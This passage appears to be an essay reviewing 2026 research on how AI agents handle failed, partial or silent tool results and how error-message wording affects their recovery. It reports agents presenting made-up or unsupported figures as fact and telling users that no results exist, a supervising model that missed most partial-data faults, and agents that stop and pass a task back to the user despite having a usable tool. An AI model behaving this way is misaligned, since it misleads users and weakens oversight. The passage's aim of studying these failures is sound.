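In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested what agents do without a clear signal. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and made the tools fail in nine ways. Of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 17.3% ended with the agent stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. In one such run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750.

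The most useful part is a smaller experiment in which the fault always occurred at the same point and only the tool's reply changed:

| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer, or failure admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, as if complete | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

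This is close to a direct comparison of silence and an error. The explicit refusal more than halved the wrong answers. It also led to the most correct answers, because agents that knew the data was unavailable could look for it elsewhere. The benefit depended on the model. The share of wrong answers fell from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the percentages will probably differ for newer agents.

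Kaynar and colleagues also added an instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. This cut wrong answers from 15% to 6% when the operating system had refused access to a file, but did not reduce them when the tool had returned partial data (38% without the instruction, 40% with it). This fits OpenAI's experience with Codex, since instructions to be open about obstacles can help only with those the agent has detected.

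A second model that supervised the agent reduced wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but it also often missed partial data. It was designed to step in after an error appeared, and it took no action in 224 of 324 runs with partial data. An exception from a library can therefore be useful even if the agent handles it badly, because other safeguards may depend on it.

### Limits that only the documentation mentions

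Libraries often describe the permitted values of an argument in the manual without checking them in code. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied the same practice in commercial web services that agents use. In one people-search service, a search limited to companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results for the seniority `vp`. The equally reasonable `vice_president` returned no results and no error, so the response looked the same as if those companies had no vice presidents.

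One study sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. When a limit was part of the *schema*, the machine-readable description of a function's arguments, all 111 requests that broke it got an error. When only the written description mentioned the limit, 44 of the 61 requests that broke it failed silently.

Twelve models then used some of these services for ordinary tasks. When a description listed every permitted value, the models usually picked the right one, even if the user had worded it differently. But one description gave only one example, "executive", out of at least eighteen accepted department names, and the models chose an unaccepted name in all 88 attempts. After the researchers put the list of accepted names in the schema, the models made this mistake in none of 89 attempts.

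The agents rarely recovered from the silent failures. In 11 of the 94 conversations that ended with an empty result, the agent tried again with a different value, but none of those attempts succeeded. In 41% of the 94, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it made up a figure.

Li and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. They are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services, and the platform itself produced 110 of the 111 honest errors. The mechanism is still easy to believe, because software can enforce a rule only if the rule is in a form it can read.

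A check against the schema misses guesses that are valid but wrong. One car search described its condition setting as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose `used` in all 23 attempts and got plausible but wrong results. The service raised no error because the call was valid. Only a complete list of options fixed this.

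Documentation also helps after an error. *Agent-Diff* (2026) gave nine models 224 tasks on business software, with and without the relevant documentation. With the documentation, recovery from wrong arguments was 21.3 percentage points higher. An agent can therefore use the two together, learning from the error that a call is wrong and from the documentation how to correct it.

### Agents that do what the message says

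Agents follow error messages closely, whereas people often skim them. *Fixed or Deleted?* reports that giving three agents findings that located each violation and stated the goal of the repair raised their repair rates by 43 to 48 percentage points, to between 69% and 93%. With that help, a mid-size model beat the largest one at a fraction of the cost.

Following a message closely is a problem if the advice suits a different reader. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested this on five OpenAI models. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools.) The agents could only call the tools they were given. In one set of tasks their login had expired, and a login tool was available:

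| Error message | Tasks recovered, average of five models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| States the cause only | 82% | 75% |
| Adds a terminal command the agent can't run | 45% | 6% |
| Adds the name of the login tool | 84% | 75% |

GPT-6 Astra stopped almost every time it was given one unsuitable sentence, usually with a final message that left the login to the user. The loss was smallest for GPT-5.5, the oldest model. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models give more weight to written instructions. This is plausible, but five models from one company can't establish a general trend. In another set of tasks, the service had refused a call because of too many requests. Agents recovered in 6% of cases when the message was "Wait before retrying." and in 88% when it also named the call to repeat.

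The result most relevant to library maintainers is that the wording of an error message hardly mattered when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument or an amount written as "40 gallons" where the tool needed a number. Recovery rates stayed within four percentage points of the rate with the bare message "Operation failed." Many ambiguous calls are also visible in the caller's code, so raising an error at all may matter more than its wording. But the mistakes tested were easy to spot, and Xu and Wu cite a study by Krishnamurthi and Flatt in which coding agents repaired fewer type errors when the messages had less detail.

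The `torch.load` error is a harder case. Its message offers `weights_only=False` as the first remedy, and many human maintainers took it. An agent that follows error messages will probably do the same, and since this usually works at once, the agent has no reason to try the second remedy. PyTorch tells developers to use this setting only if they trust the file's source, which is difficult for an agent to check if it has only a path on a disk. No experiment seems to have measured how often agents choose the unsafe remedy. PyTorch's maintainers could name `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` in the message. A person may not bother to run the function, but an agent can do so immediately and show the user the list of unsafe globals.

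Smaller models need more help recovering from errors. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that a bare error message often produced an apology instead of another attempt, so the software it describes adds advice for each of six types of error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) repeated the error in a new message with a sentence of guidance. Success on tasks with explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 for those with 32 to 70 billion. The added message made no measurable difference on 24 tasks that mixed visible failures with silently corrupted data.

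Whoever builds the agent decides on these additions, since a library's maintainers control only the original text. An agent may also fail to fix an error that is visible to it. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that successful and failed coding runs contained observable error signals at similar rates, but differed in whether the agent acted on them.

### The missing test of warnings

None of these experiments compares an error, a warning and a documented default for the same ambiguous library call. Kaynar and colleagues come closest, but their tools either refused or returned bad data, and none returned a result with a warning. An agent might handle warnings better than a person because it reads the program's output after every run. It would still miss warnings that Python hides, such as urllib3's warning about the Kubernetes client.

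This comparison would cost much less than the PyCrypto warning study because researchers wouldn't have to recruit developers. They could give an agent the same task with three versions of a library and count how often it made a repair, hid an exception or reported a fault to the user. A thousand runs of one model would show only how that model behaves, so researchers would need to test many tasks and models, and repeat the test as new models came out.
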